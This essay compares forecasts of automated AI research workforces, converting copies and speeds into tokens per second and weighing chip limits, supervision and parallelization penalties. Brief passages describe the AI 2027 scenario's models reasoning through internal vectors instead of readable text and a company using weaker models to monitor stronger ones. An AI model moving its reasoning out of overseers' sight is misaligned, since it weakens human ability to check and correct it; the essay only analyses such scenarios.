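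For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, writes 62.2 tokens a second, according to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The last column of the table converts this speed into each author's unit.

| Author or text | Human thinking rate (tokens per second) | Forecast speed | Forecast in tokens per second | Claude Fable 5.1 by this human rate |
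|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 8.3 | 5x (0.5x to 20x) | 42 (4 to 167) | 7.5x |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.7 | 10x, rising to 100x | 17, rising to 167 | 37x |
| *AI 2027* | 13.3 | 30x, then 50x | 400, then 667 | 4.7x |
| Amodei | Not stated | 10x to 100x | From 17–167 to 133–1,333, depending on the human rate | Not defined |

Today's models already think as fast as Amodei's geniuses if one uses Aschenbrenner's figure for human thinking speed, but not yet if one uses either of the other two. Measured in tokens, which requires no assumption about people, Fable 5.1 passed Steinhardt's median for 2030 about four years early. It is still more than six times slower than the copies in the scenario's March 2027.

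Customers can pay for more speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, at 52.8 tokens a second, with a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast. That would be about 130 tokens a second, or 16 times human speed by Steinhardt's rate and 10 times by the scenario's.

### Tokens of reasoning and the time a task takes

In 2023 a model's output was mostly its answer. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and users often see little or none of that reasoning. The hidden tokens take as long to generate as the visible ones. When Dean estimated how much OpenAI's staff used such models in 2024, he assumed eight tokens of reasoning for each token of answer. At that ratio Fable 5.1 would deliver about seven tokens of finished text a second, or 310 words a minute, which is still about twice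 as fast as people talk.

The comparison should include the model's reasoning, since people also think before they write and the human rates above are meant to be rates of thinking. But output speed doesn't indicate how much reasoning a task will take. A model that generates tokens twice as fast as its predecessor but needs three times as many will take longer to finish.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner grants that future models will use more tokens to reason, but says he has already allowed for this by counting a person as 100 tokens a minute. That is enough only if a model can do a minute of a researcher's work in about 100 tokens, or an eight-hour day's work in 48,000. Steinhardt's rate allows 240,000 tokens for the same day, and the scenario's allows 384,000. If an AI researcher needed a million tokens to do what a person does in a day, all three rates would overstate its working speed,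 Aschenbrenner's by a factor of about 20.

A better measure is how long a model takes to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* lists time per task and the wait for the first token of the final answer separately from output speed. Token use also seems to have changed from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. The most likely explanation is that the newer model writes more for each task. It wrote 110 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, which would take a single copy about 20 days at 62 tokens a second.

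*AI 2027* describes a change that would make tokens an even less useful measure of how fast a copy thinks. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain's models start to reason partly without text, by passing their internal vectors of numbers back to their own earlier layers. A token carries about 17 bits of information, and the scenario estimates that such a vector could carry over a thousand times more. A copy that reasoned this way could think much faster than its tokens per second suggest. By September, the copies run at "50x", a speed defined in words per second, but they no longer do most of their thinking in words. When the scenario came out, its authors believed that no leading company had yet used this method in its main models.

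### Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed

Output speed also depends on how the operator arranges the chips. Steinhardt's 2022 blog post *How fast can we perform a forward pass* calculates how much speed an operator could gain this way. His essay on GPT2030 uses the result that an operator can replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times as fast. This reduces throughput, the total number of tokens that all the copies produce per second, by a factor of k.

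The rule follows from how a model generates a token. It carries out a long series of matrix multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. The operator can cut every matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. Suppose the operator makes the blocks k times smaller on each side and has the chips handle k times fewer requests at once. Each chip then has k³ times less arithmetic to do at each step, but only k² times less data to fetch. Because it has to wait for the data, it finishes each step k² times sooner and does useful arithmetic for only 1/k of the time.

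Each copy now runs k² times as fast while the chips produce 1/k as many tokens. Since the number of copies is throughput divided by speed, it falls by k³. The chips that trained GPT2030 could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5x. Starting from there, the rule gives:

| k | Speed of each copy | Copies | Throughput in human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
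| 2 | 20x | 37,500 | 750,000 |
| 5 | 125x | 2,400 | 300,000 |

At 125x, a copy would do a day's thinking in under 12 minutes, but the company would have 2,400 copies instead of 300,000.

The error that Davidson caught in Steinhardt's essay seems to come from misapplying this rule. Steinhardt wrote that instead of 1.8 million copies at 5x, a company could run a fifth as many, or 360,000, at 125x. But it is total throughput that would fall to a fifth. Since each copy would also run 25 times faster, the number of copies would fall to 14,400.

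Aschenbrenner uses the rule and credits it to Steinhardt. In the main text of *Situational Awareness*, he says a company could go from about 5x to about 100x speed by running "only" a million copies, and he cites the rule in a footnote as his source. He overstates its range. Steinhardt thought it would hold for speedups (k²) of at least 100, but Aschenbrenner's footnote applies it to k of 100, which would be a 10,000-fold speedup.

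A bigger problem is that he applies the rule to human-equivalents, which already include the speed of each copy, instead of to the number of copies. Going from 5x to 100x is a 20-fold speedup, so k is about 4.5 and the company gives up 89 copies for each fast one. If it started with 100 million copies at 5x, it would end up with 1.1 million, which matches his figure. But 100 million human-equivalents at 5x are only 20 million copies, so the trade leaves about 220,000. A million copies at 100x would also produce as much as 100 million people, which was the company's total output before the trade, although the trade should have reduced that output by more than three-quarters.

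The slip matters less to Aschenbrenner's argument because he expected most of the speed to come from better algorithms. An algorithm that needs less computation per token makes copies faster without reducing their number. He uses this reasoning to reach 100 million researchers who each work at 100x, though here too he treats human-equivalents as copies.

### What real chips allow

Steinhardt's derivation leaves out latency, the fixed delay each time chips exchange data, though he noted that it would eventually limit speed. In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil cites Steinhardt's argument and asks why, if it is right, companies don't serve their models much faster.

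Erdil argues that latency limits how fast each copy can think. After each multiplication, the chips have to combine their partial results before the next can begin, and this takes longer when more chips share the work. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the time needed to read the weights is inversely proportional to the number of chips, but the time spent combining results grows with the square root of that number, so beyond a certain point adding chips makes the AI model slower.

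This limits speed even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. Steinhardt had estimated that a cluster of A100 chips could run Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens a second. Erdil's simple model gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second for a language model of the same size on the newer H100. His full model accounts for more of the delays in real hardware and assumes that a small language model drafts text ahead of the large one. He used it to estimate maximums of 106 tokens a second for GPT-4, based on a reported description of its design, and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, the fastest of the five language models he examined. Steinhardt's figure of 125x would require over 1,000 tokens a second.

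Steinhardt calculated how fast each generation of chip could run a model at full efficiency, and by his figures the newer H100 was 12 times slower than the A100. Much of that gap comes from comparing the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the A100's in 16-bit. With 16-bit figures for both, the H100 is about three times slower. This is because its arithmetic has sped up more than its memory, so it needs bigger blocks to reach full efficiency.

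*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports measurements on current hardware. In one example, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts the output of each chip from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. This roughly tenfold speedup reduces throughput by a factor of about 30, compared with the factor of about three expected from Steinhardt's rule.

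Dean's memory-based calculation for *AI 2027* gives a different curve. At the slow extreme, 1,000 of his future chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. At the fast extreme, he spreads each model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies, so the same chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Speed rises 30-fold while the number of copies falls 440-fold, compared with about 164-fold under the rule. Each fast copy uses so much more hardware because only ten copies share each reading of the weights, instead of 440.

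Between the extremes, he gives up much less throughput for speed. For early 2027 he chose 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, on chips that could have run 1.76 million at 45. Each copy runs about five times as fast, while the fleet's total throughput falls by only about an eighth. One way to reach this speed is to spread the model over four chips that together serve 300 copies. With that many copies, the chips spend more time reading the copies' records of their own text than reading the shared weights, so having fewer copies share the weights reduces throughput only a little.

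| Trade | Speedup | Fall in number of copies | Fall according to Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, from the slowest setup to his choice for early 2027 | 5-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Dean, from the slowest setup to the fastest | 30-fold | 440-fold | 164-fold |
| Shan and colleagues, measured | 10-fold | About 300-fold | 34-fold |

Dean didn't fully account for delays between chips, but he was fairly confident that they wouldn't change his curves much. That looks optimistic given the measurements, at least for ordinary graphics chips. His view is partly defensible because each of his specialized chips replaces 100 H100s, so much of the communication that slows a present-day cluster would take place inside a single chip. Companies such as Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, already sell similar hardware, and Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI and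 other leading laboratories have been evaluating such systems.

Software can also recover some of the lost speed. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read its memory fast enough to produce about 3,000 tokens a second from GLM-5, a large open-weight model, but real systems are far slower. Ordinary software runs thousands of small programs one after another, and at high speeds most of the time goes to starting and stopping them. A system called TileRT combines them into one program that runs continuously. In tests on such a server, it reached 494 tokens a second with short inputs and 340 with inputs of 8,000 tokens. That is roughly the speed of the scenario's copies in March 2027, but TileRT serves only one request at a time, so each copy would occupy eight chips. A million copies would need eight million B200s, roughly equal in computing power to all the AI chips sold worldwide by the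 end of 2025. The copies would probably also be slower on real projects, since recorded sessions of coding agents have a median input of 140,000 tokens.

### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Given how much throughput it costs, a company needs a good reason to want faster copies. When a reader asked Steinhardt why he had studied the speed of a single forward pass, he answered that if AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly the research happens. A large number of copies doesn't guarantee that. They can try many approaches to a problem at once, but if each step depends on the result of the last, the work takes as long as one copy needs to go through all the steps. A chain of reasoning that would take a person a year takes a copy 2.4 months at 5x and three days at 125x, however many other copies are running. (How far research divides into separate pieces is a question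 about what each copy is worth.)

Buyers of AI models already seem to value speed highly. Erdil compared the prices and speeds on offer with what was possible under his model, and could explain them only if the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. Under Steinhardt's rule, the cost of a token rises only with the square root of its speed, so these buyers would keep paying for more speed as long as the rule held. Sellers stop at around 100 tokens a second because the real cost starts to climb much more steeply there.

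Dean assumed that OpenBrain would value speed and the number of copies about equally during 2027. He expected it to shift toward faster copies in 2028, as extra copies became less useful and the company had time to manufacture newly invented hardware.

Fast copies lose some of their advantage whenever they have to wait for people. Steinhardt guessed that a copy would need steering after several days' worth of human work, which at 5x human speed means every several hours. At 125x, a copy that needs steering after three eight-hour days' worth of work would need it about every 12 minutes. In *AI 2027*, the human researchers work in shifts around the clock in June 2027 to keep up with copies that make a week's worth of progress overnight.

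## The scenarios compared in one unit

Steinhardt's figures amount to 1.5 million human-equivalents and Aschenbrenner's to 100 million, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the authors assumed different human thinking rates. Multiplying each scenario's number of copies by their speed relative to a human and by its author's human rate gives the total tokens per second. Dividing every total by Steinhardt's human rate of 500 tokens a minute (8.33 a second) puts all the scenarios on one scale.

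- **Steinhardt, for 2030.** 1.5 million copies at 500 tokens a minute produce 12.5 million tokens a second. (Finishing his 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take 75 million a second.)
- **Aschenbrenner, for 2027.** In *Situational Awareness*, 100 million human-equivalents think at 100 tokens a minute each, which makes 167 million tokens a second, or 20 million people at Steinhardt's rate. Without Aschenbrenner's rounding, the figures are 139 million tokens and 17 million people.
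- **OpenBrain, for 2027.** The human rate in *AI 2027* is ten words a second, or 13.3 tokens. In March, 200,000 copies at 30 times that rate produce 80 million tokens a second. In September, 300,000 copies at 50 times produce 200 million.
- **Amodei, for about 2027.** He gives no human rate. At Steinhardt's, each million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed produce 83 to 833 million tokens a second. At Aschenbrenner's, they produce a fifth of that.

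| Scenario | Date | Chips that run the copies | Tokens per second | Human-equivalents, author's own rate | Human-equivalents, 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2030 | All those used for one training run | 12.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | Half of the company's fleet | 167 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| OpenBrain | March 2027 | 6% of the company's fleet | 80 million | 6 million | 9.6 million |
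| OpenBrain | September 2027 | 6% of the company's fleet | 200 million | 15 million | 24 million |
| Amodei, per million copies | About 2027 | Those used to train the model | 83–833 million | 10–100 million | 10–100 million |

Aschenbrenner's workforce is nearly seven times as large as OpenBrain's September workforce by the authors' own rates, but slightly smaller when both are measured in tokens.

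Amodei wrote of "millions" of copies, which implies at least about two million running at ten times human speed. Together they would generate 167 million tokens a second, the same as Aschenbrenner's total. The chips for the training run that Dean projected for 2026–27 could generate only about 32 million tokens a second. The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's 2026 essay would need 4.2 billion tokens a second at ten times human speed.

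### Where the differences come from

To separate the causes, we also need to count each author's chips in the same unit, H100-equivalents. Training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 1.2 years, as Steinhardt assumed, takes about 660,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100-equivalents are about ten million H100-equivalents. Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 12 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, about 800,000 of which run AI researchers.

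The table shows what each factor multiplies Steinhardt's 1.5 million by to reach the other two totals.

| Factor | To Aschenbrenner | To OpenBrain, September 2027 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking rate | × 5 | × 0.6 | Unit |
| Chips counted | × 15 | × 18 | Assumption |
| Share of them running copies | × 0.5 | × 0.07 | Assumption |
| Tokens per second from each chip | × 1.8 | × 13 | Assumption |
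| All four together | × 67 | × 10 | |

Of the four factors, only the human thinking rate simply converts units. It affects the estimate of how many people the machines could replace, but not how much the machines produce. The other three factors are claims about the world that could be wrong.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* reach similar totals because two large differences nearly cancel. Aschenbrenner has over six times as many chips running copies, while each chip in *AI 2027* produces over seven times as many tokens. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either total is right.

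Model size explains only part of the gap in output per chip. Steinhardt never states the size of GPT2030, but his training compute and overhang together imply about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, or roughly ten trillion weights, the same size as Dean's model in early 2027. Yet in March of Dean's scenario, each H100-equivalent produces about 200 tokens a second, compared with 19 in Steinhardt's calculation and about 30 in Aschenbrenner's. By September, Dean's model has shrunk to five trillion weights as the company learns to get the same ability from smaller models, but most of the gap already existed in March.

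The rest comes from efficiency. Steinhardt in effect assumes that the model runs at the speed of a training run, in 16-bit arithmetic. Dean assumes four-bit weights and specialized chips with twice as much memory bandwidth, relative to their arithmetic speed, as an H100. He also assumes that the chips achieve their full bandwidth.

Dean doesn't check whether the chips could do the arithmetic in time. If the model used all ten trillion weights for every token, generating 200 tokens a second would require 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second from each H100-equivalent. That is four times its 16-bit rating, and about the theoretical maximum for 4-bit arithmetic on chips built for it. Chips don't reach their theoretical maximum in practice. The speed is feasible if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. Dean's example of such a model needs about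 a quarter of the arithmetic that his size measure would imply.

### Dean's conflicting totals for 2027

The summary of Dean's supplement lists a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of 2027, which would produce 667 million tokens a second, or 80 million human-equivalents. His detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the same date, which would produce only 258 million tokens a second, or 31 million human-equivalents.

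He also puts the 2027 average at around 300,000 copies running at around 20 times human speed. That would be 80 million tokens a second, about half the average of the four quarterly figures in his table.

Part of the gap at the end of the year may come from confusing words with tokens. A speed of 430 words a second would be 43 times the scenario's human rate, fairly close to the summary's 50, but 430 tokens a second is only 32 times the human rate. This confusion wouldn't explain the missing 400,000 copies.

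The table matches the scenario better than the summary does. It implies 69 million tokens a second in the first quarter and 180 million in the third, close to the scenario's 80 million in March and 200 million in September. But the summary may be closer to what Dean's assumptions imply for December. By then his model has shrunk to a fifth of its original size, yet in the table each chip's output has risen by only half. By his method, the chips in the table could run a million copies of the smaller model at 667 tokens a second each, provided that each copy's cache also shrank about threefold.

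### What the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of world token capacity covers 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 and mounted in racks of 72. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly eight million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

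The calculation treats reading and writing separately. A model reads its whole input in parallel, so arithmetic limits how fast it reads. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes, as in Dean's calculation. A well-run server overlaps the two, reading the next requests while the current ones wait for data from memory. The time a rack needs for a batch of requests is then the time taken by all the arithmetic or by all the data movement, whichever is longer.

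For requests that read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Fetching the weights 1,000 times takes most of a second, but each fetch serves every request in the batch. With about 870 requests at once, arithmetic becomes the limit, and in theory a rack produces over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch then compared its predictions with measured runs and concluded that chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and lose five milliseconds at each step, on top of the bandwidth losses that also apply to Dean's speeds. These losses lower the figure to 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

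| Tokens read and written per request | World's Blackwell chips, tokens per second | Per H100-equivalent, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2,500 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 750 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 60 |

OpenBrain's 200 million tokens a second in September 2027 would have used 1% of this capacity on the shortest requests and 40% on the longest. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, at ten times human speed, would have used about 70% of it on medium-length requests. Epoch expected capacity to multiply by 3.4 each year, which would make it nearly 12 times as large by the end of 2027. At the 4.6-fold annual growth Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would be 21 times as large by then.

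These percentages make the scenarios look more achievable than they are, because Kimi K2.6 takes much less compute to run than the models they describe. Dean's copies average 20,000 tokens of context, which is closest to Epoch's middle case, where an H100-equivalent produces about 750 tokens a second. Dean expected more than a quarter of that from a model ten times as large, which looks optimistic on ordinary chips. However, Epoch treats every request as new, so the model has to read all of its input each time. An agent that kept most of its earlier text in the cache would have less to read and could produce more. Steinhardt's and Aschenbrenner's figures of 19 and about 30 tokens a second per chip look much more achievable.

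A later estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), counts running copies, or agents, directly. It starts with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, calculates how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable current models. Since agents don't stop for nights or weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

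In the scenario, the leading company has 20% of the world's chips and uses 6% of those for AI researchers. Applied to this estimate, those shares give it 1.2% of the agents, or between 400,000 and two million. The scenario's 300,000 copies and the 600,000 in Dean's table are therefore quite plausible as numbers of copies, but their speed is harder to support. Running without pauses at Claude Fable 5.1's 62 tokens a second, the agents would produce 25 to 130 million tokens a second, at most about half the figure in Dean's table for the end of 2027.

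### What models already produce

In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is 1.5 million tokens a second, or 185,000 human-equivalents. Allowing for growth during the year, Dean estimated that OpenAI's output averaged about a trillion tokens a day in 2024, or 12 million a second. That is nearly as much as Steinhardt's copies would produce in 2030, but it came from much smaller models. Dean puts GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of that year, at about 200 billion active weights, a fiftieth of the size Steinhardt's figures imply for GPT2030.

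Google's output of perhaps 130 million tokens a second falls between OpenBrain's totals for March and September 2027. Epoch cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about five billion tokens a second. Most of these are presumably input. If the ratio of input to output is the same as Epoch assumed for Google, the world's models generate about 570 million tokens a second, equal to 68 million people thinking without a break. Both Google's total and the worldwide total have been growing about tenfold a year.

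So by quantity alone, one company already produces as much text as the workforces in these scenarios. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) roughly estimate that OpenAI had enough hardware in October 2025 for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

The scenarios count AI researchers working inside a laboratory, and hardly any of this output comes from them. A single company's own use is much smaller. According to Epoch, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, they wrote about 900,000 tokens a second, or a little over one human-equivalent per employee.

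An Anthropic experiment also gives a rough figure for a single AI researcher. Each automated researcher in it cost about $22 an hour. *Model size scaling*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares this with the price of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model, $25 per million tokens written. At that price, $22 would buy at most 880,000 tokens an hour, or 244 a second, which is 29 human-equivalents at Steinhardt's rate. The real number must be lower, because part of the $22 paid for text that the model read. A copy in the scenario's March 2027 produces 48 human-equivalents.

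## Whether a copy is worth a researcher

Human-equivalents measure how much text a workforce produces, but a company that wants to automate research also needs to know how useful that text is. Forecasts differ widely on this. Steinhardt warned against treating a copy as a person, Aschenbrenner treated each human-equivalent as a first-rate researcher, and *AI 2027* counted four copies as one excellent programmer.

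### The limits of skill and supervision

Steinhardt called GPT2030 a "sped-up worker" to avoid calling it a sped-up human. People's abilities come from evolution and a model's from internet data, so he saw no reason for the two to be good at the same things. He thought that by the time a model matched people at understanding video, it would probably be well ahead of them at mathematics and programming. He gave even odds that GPT2030 would beat the median mathematician at a large university at proving theorems picked at random from a journal. He gave only a 40% chance that any general-purpose model of 2030 could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari by itself.

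Running such a worker faster lets it do more with the skills it has but doesn't supply the ones it lacks. Steinhardt guessed that a machine learning graduate student in 2030 might have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. That would be a large gain, but far smaller than adding a million researchers.

He also expected copies to need supervision. The models of 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they got stuck, and his rough guess was that GPT2030 would manage several days' worth of human work. The chips that trained GPT2030 could do the work of 1.5 million people working around the clock, which is three eight-hour days' worth per person every 24 hours. If a copy needs steering after every three days' worth of work, people would still have to step in 1.5 million times a day, whether the company runs many slow copies or a few fast ones. At 15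 minutes a time (an illustrative figure), this would take 47,000 people working full time. A company with 3,000 employees could supervise about 6% of the copies' work if its employees did nothing else.

The problem shrinks if copies can work alone for longer. With the same 15 minutes per check, those 3,000 employees could supervise the entire workforce once each copy could do about 47 working days' worth of work at a stretch, or a little over two months' worth. (Fifteen minutes becomes less realistic as the work gets longer, since there is more to check.)

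Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought this change would come quickly. In a 2023 reply to the essay, he asked where the guess of several days came from. He predicted that once a model could reliably work for one human day on many kinds of task, it would very rapidly learn to keep going for weeks, months, years and finally without limit, because the ability would generalize. Presumably a model that can notice its mistakes and change its plan during a one-day task can do much the same during a longer one.

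The trend that *AI 2027* cites is fast, but slower than Kokotajlo's prediction. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, or nearly five years at the slower pace and under three at the faster one. *AI 2027* comes closer to Kokotajlo's prediction because it assumes that the doublings keep speeding up. In the scenario, by March 2027 a model succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that would take a person years. In July 2025 the team moved their median forecast for a fully automated coder a year and a half later.

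A copy that succeeded at four out of five tasks would still leave a supervisor plenty to do. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and nobody corrected the failures, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time.

### Radfords, coders and copies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million automated versions of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Aschenbrenner tells readers not to picture automated interns, which he expected to arrive earlier. He thinks just about every researcher at OpenAI would agree that ten Radfords, let alone a million, running at 10 or 100 times human speed could quickly solve very many of the company's problems. That is easy to believe of ten Radfords, but it is little evidence of how much the rest of the 100 million would add.

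Aschenbrenner does allow for AI's skills being uneven. If AI could do 70% of a job, the people doing the other 30% would soon become the bottleneck. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only 3.3 times as fast. He thought the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and that this would probably delay things by a couple of years. He guessed that early versions of an automated researcher would appear in 2026 or 2027, with full automation by 2028.

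The 100 million Radfords therefore come at the end of this period, while Steinhardt's odd worker fits the beginning. The two accounts disagree more about how long the half-automated stage will last than about what a half-automated researcher is worth.

The 2027 scenario goes through both stages in under two years. Agent-1, the model of early 2026, is like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-2, in January 2027, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. Each of OpenBrain's researchers now manages a team of copies, but large organizations of Agent-2 copies don't work very well. Agent-3 can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any person.

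*AI 2027* equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, sped up 30 times. The Agent-3 copies themselves run at that speed, so the conversion reduces only their number, by a factor of four. A footnote describes each automated coder as a scaffold, meaning software that coordinates several running models on one job. Each scaffold contains the equivalent of roughly eight Agent-3 copies on average, though some of these may be smaller or specialized models that handle parts of the task. At eight copies per coder, 200,000 copies would make only 25,000 coders, and the footnote does not reconcile this with the 50,000 in the text.

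| Copies per coder | Coders at 30x | Human-equivalents after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 200,000 | 6 million |
| 4 (main text) | 50,000 | 1.5 million |
| 8 (footnote) | 25,000 | 750,000 |

Even the discounted workforce can replace people only at coding. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because they have skills the copies lack, such as research taste and the ability to manage teams. In June most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully, yet research would slow by half if they all left.

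OpenBrain also runs short of supervisors. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, and it produces so many tokens that they can read only a small fraction. The company has Agent-2 help with the monitoring, which avoids Steinhardt's limit on supervision by using supervisors that are less capable than the workers.

### What copies gain by working together

Copies avoid some of the inefficiencies of large human workforces. They don't need to be trained separately, and Aschenbrenner adds that they wouldn't politick and would work at peak energy day and night.

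A company can also start copies when it needs them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers in a field within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Their table of digital intelligence's advantages also lists faster input and output, faster thinking, larger working memory and the ability to move between computers. They caution that training copies on each other's experience has limits, because a copy can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of another's actions.

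Copies may also need less management. Human organizations have layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a limited number of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk, almost literally, to every employee. Aschenbrenner likewise expected vast numbers of copies to share context, perhaps by reading each other's internal vectors directly.

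But shared context takes up chip memory that could otherwise hold more copies. If 1,000 copies each write a 1,000-token update for all the others to read, each copy has to read about a million tokens. With 200,000 copies, each would have to read 200 million. To keep most of its copies running, the company would have to summarize the updates or restrict who reads what, which would bring back some of the management it hoped to avoid. Genewein and colleagues also expect coordination to take more resources as a group grows on a fixed budget.

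### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Suppose a thousand copies each choose one of a thousand promising ideas to test. If they choose independently and at random, they will cover only about 632 of the ideas, because many copies will pick the same one. Copies of one model are likely to cover fewer, since they share the same weights and tend to favor the same ideas. If half of them choose among the ten most obvious ideas and the rest choose at random, the group covers about 400. A coordinator could prevent the overlap by assigning each copy an idea from a list, but coming up with the list is a large part of research.

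Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days. If 95 days of the work can be split up and the other five consist of steps that each need the previous step's result, a thousand copies would finish in 5.1 days. That is about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies would be hardly any faster.

Economic growth models often represent all such losses with a single number, λ (lambda), between zero and one. In these models, N researchers make progress N^λ times as fast as one researcher, and the shortfall from N times is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about 32 researchers working without any penalty, and if λ is 0.75, they are worth about 178.

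This penalty applies to adding copies but not to speeding them up, because a faster copy also finishes sequential steps sooner. Two workforces with the same number of human-equivalents can therefore differ greatly in value. The table shows this for the 100 million human-equivalents in *Situational Awareness*, measured in units of one person's research output.

| Workforce | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 0.75 |
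|---|---|---|
| 20 million copies at 5x | 22,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 million copies at 100x, with the same total output | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 220,000 copies at 100x, after the loss of output under Steinhardt's rule | 47,000 | 1.0 million |

Under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed, the company does better with fewer, faster copies whenever λ is below two-thirds. With a milder penalty (a higher λ), it does better to keep the larger number of slow copies.

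Aschenbrenner's numbers imply a much harsher penalty. He describes a tenfold acceleration from a million times more research effort as conservative. Taken at face value, that corresponds to a λ of one-sixth, which would make a thousand copies worth about three. Much of this reflects his view that the copies would run short of computing power for experiments, so it isn't a measure of duplication alone. But if returns to numbers are anywhere near this low, it hardly matters how many copies equal one person. Counting four copies as one coder would reduce the pace of research by only a fifth, and choosing eight instead of four would reduce it by another tenth or so. It would matter far more whether copies could do the whole job, including the parts that still need people. *AI 2027* also predicts steep losses. It estimates that its huge workforce of coders would make algorithms improve "only"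 four times as fast, partly because of diminishing returns to coding labor.

A value of λ estimated from human researchers might be too high or too low for AI. Copies are more alike than human colleagues, which should increase duplication, but they could also keep better track of each other's work. In the 2027 scenario, when human researchers propose an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier.

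Genewein and colleagues think that groups of people gain from splitting up work and from bringing together specialists who know different things. They consider it an open question whether copies of one model, given different instructions, can get the second benefit, and they think today's groups of AI agents often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from specialization. They also discuss their colleague Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that models trained on human writing might be unable to form truly new concepts. They suggest that a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, adding identical copies wouldn't give any of them that ability, although Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group might still achieve far more than a single copy.

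Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why academics don't contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories if more effort speeds up progress so dramatically. At least tens of thousands of them already do research on machine learning. The comparison is suggestive, but academics lack the laboratories' computing power and much of their unpublished knowledge. Copies inside a company would have the knowledge but would still have to share the computing power.

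### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that carry a $1 million prize each. OpenAI's researchers had heard rumors that someone had solved two of them, and on September 1 they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

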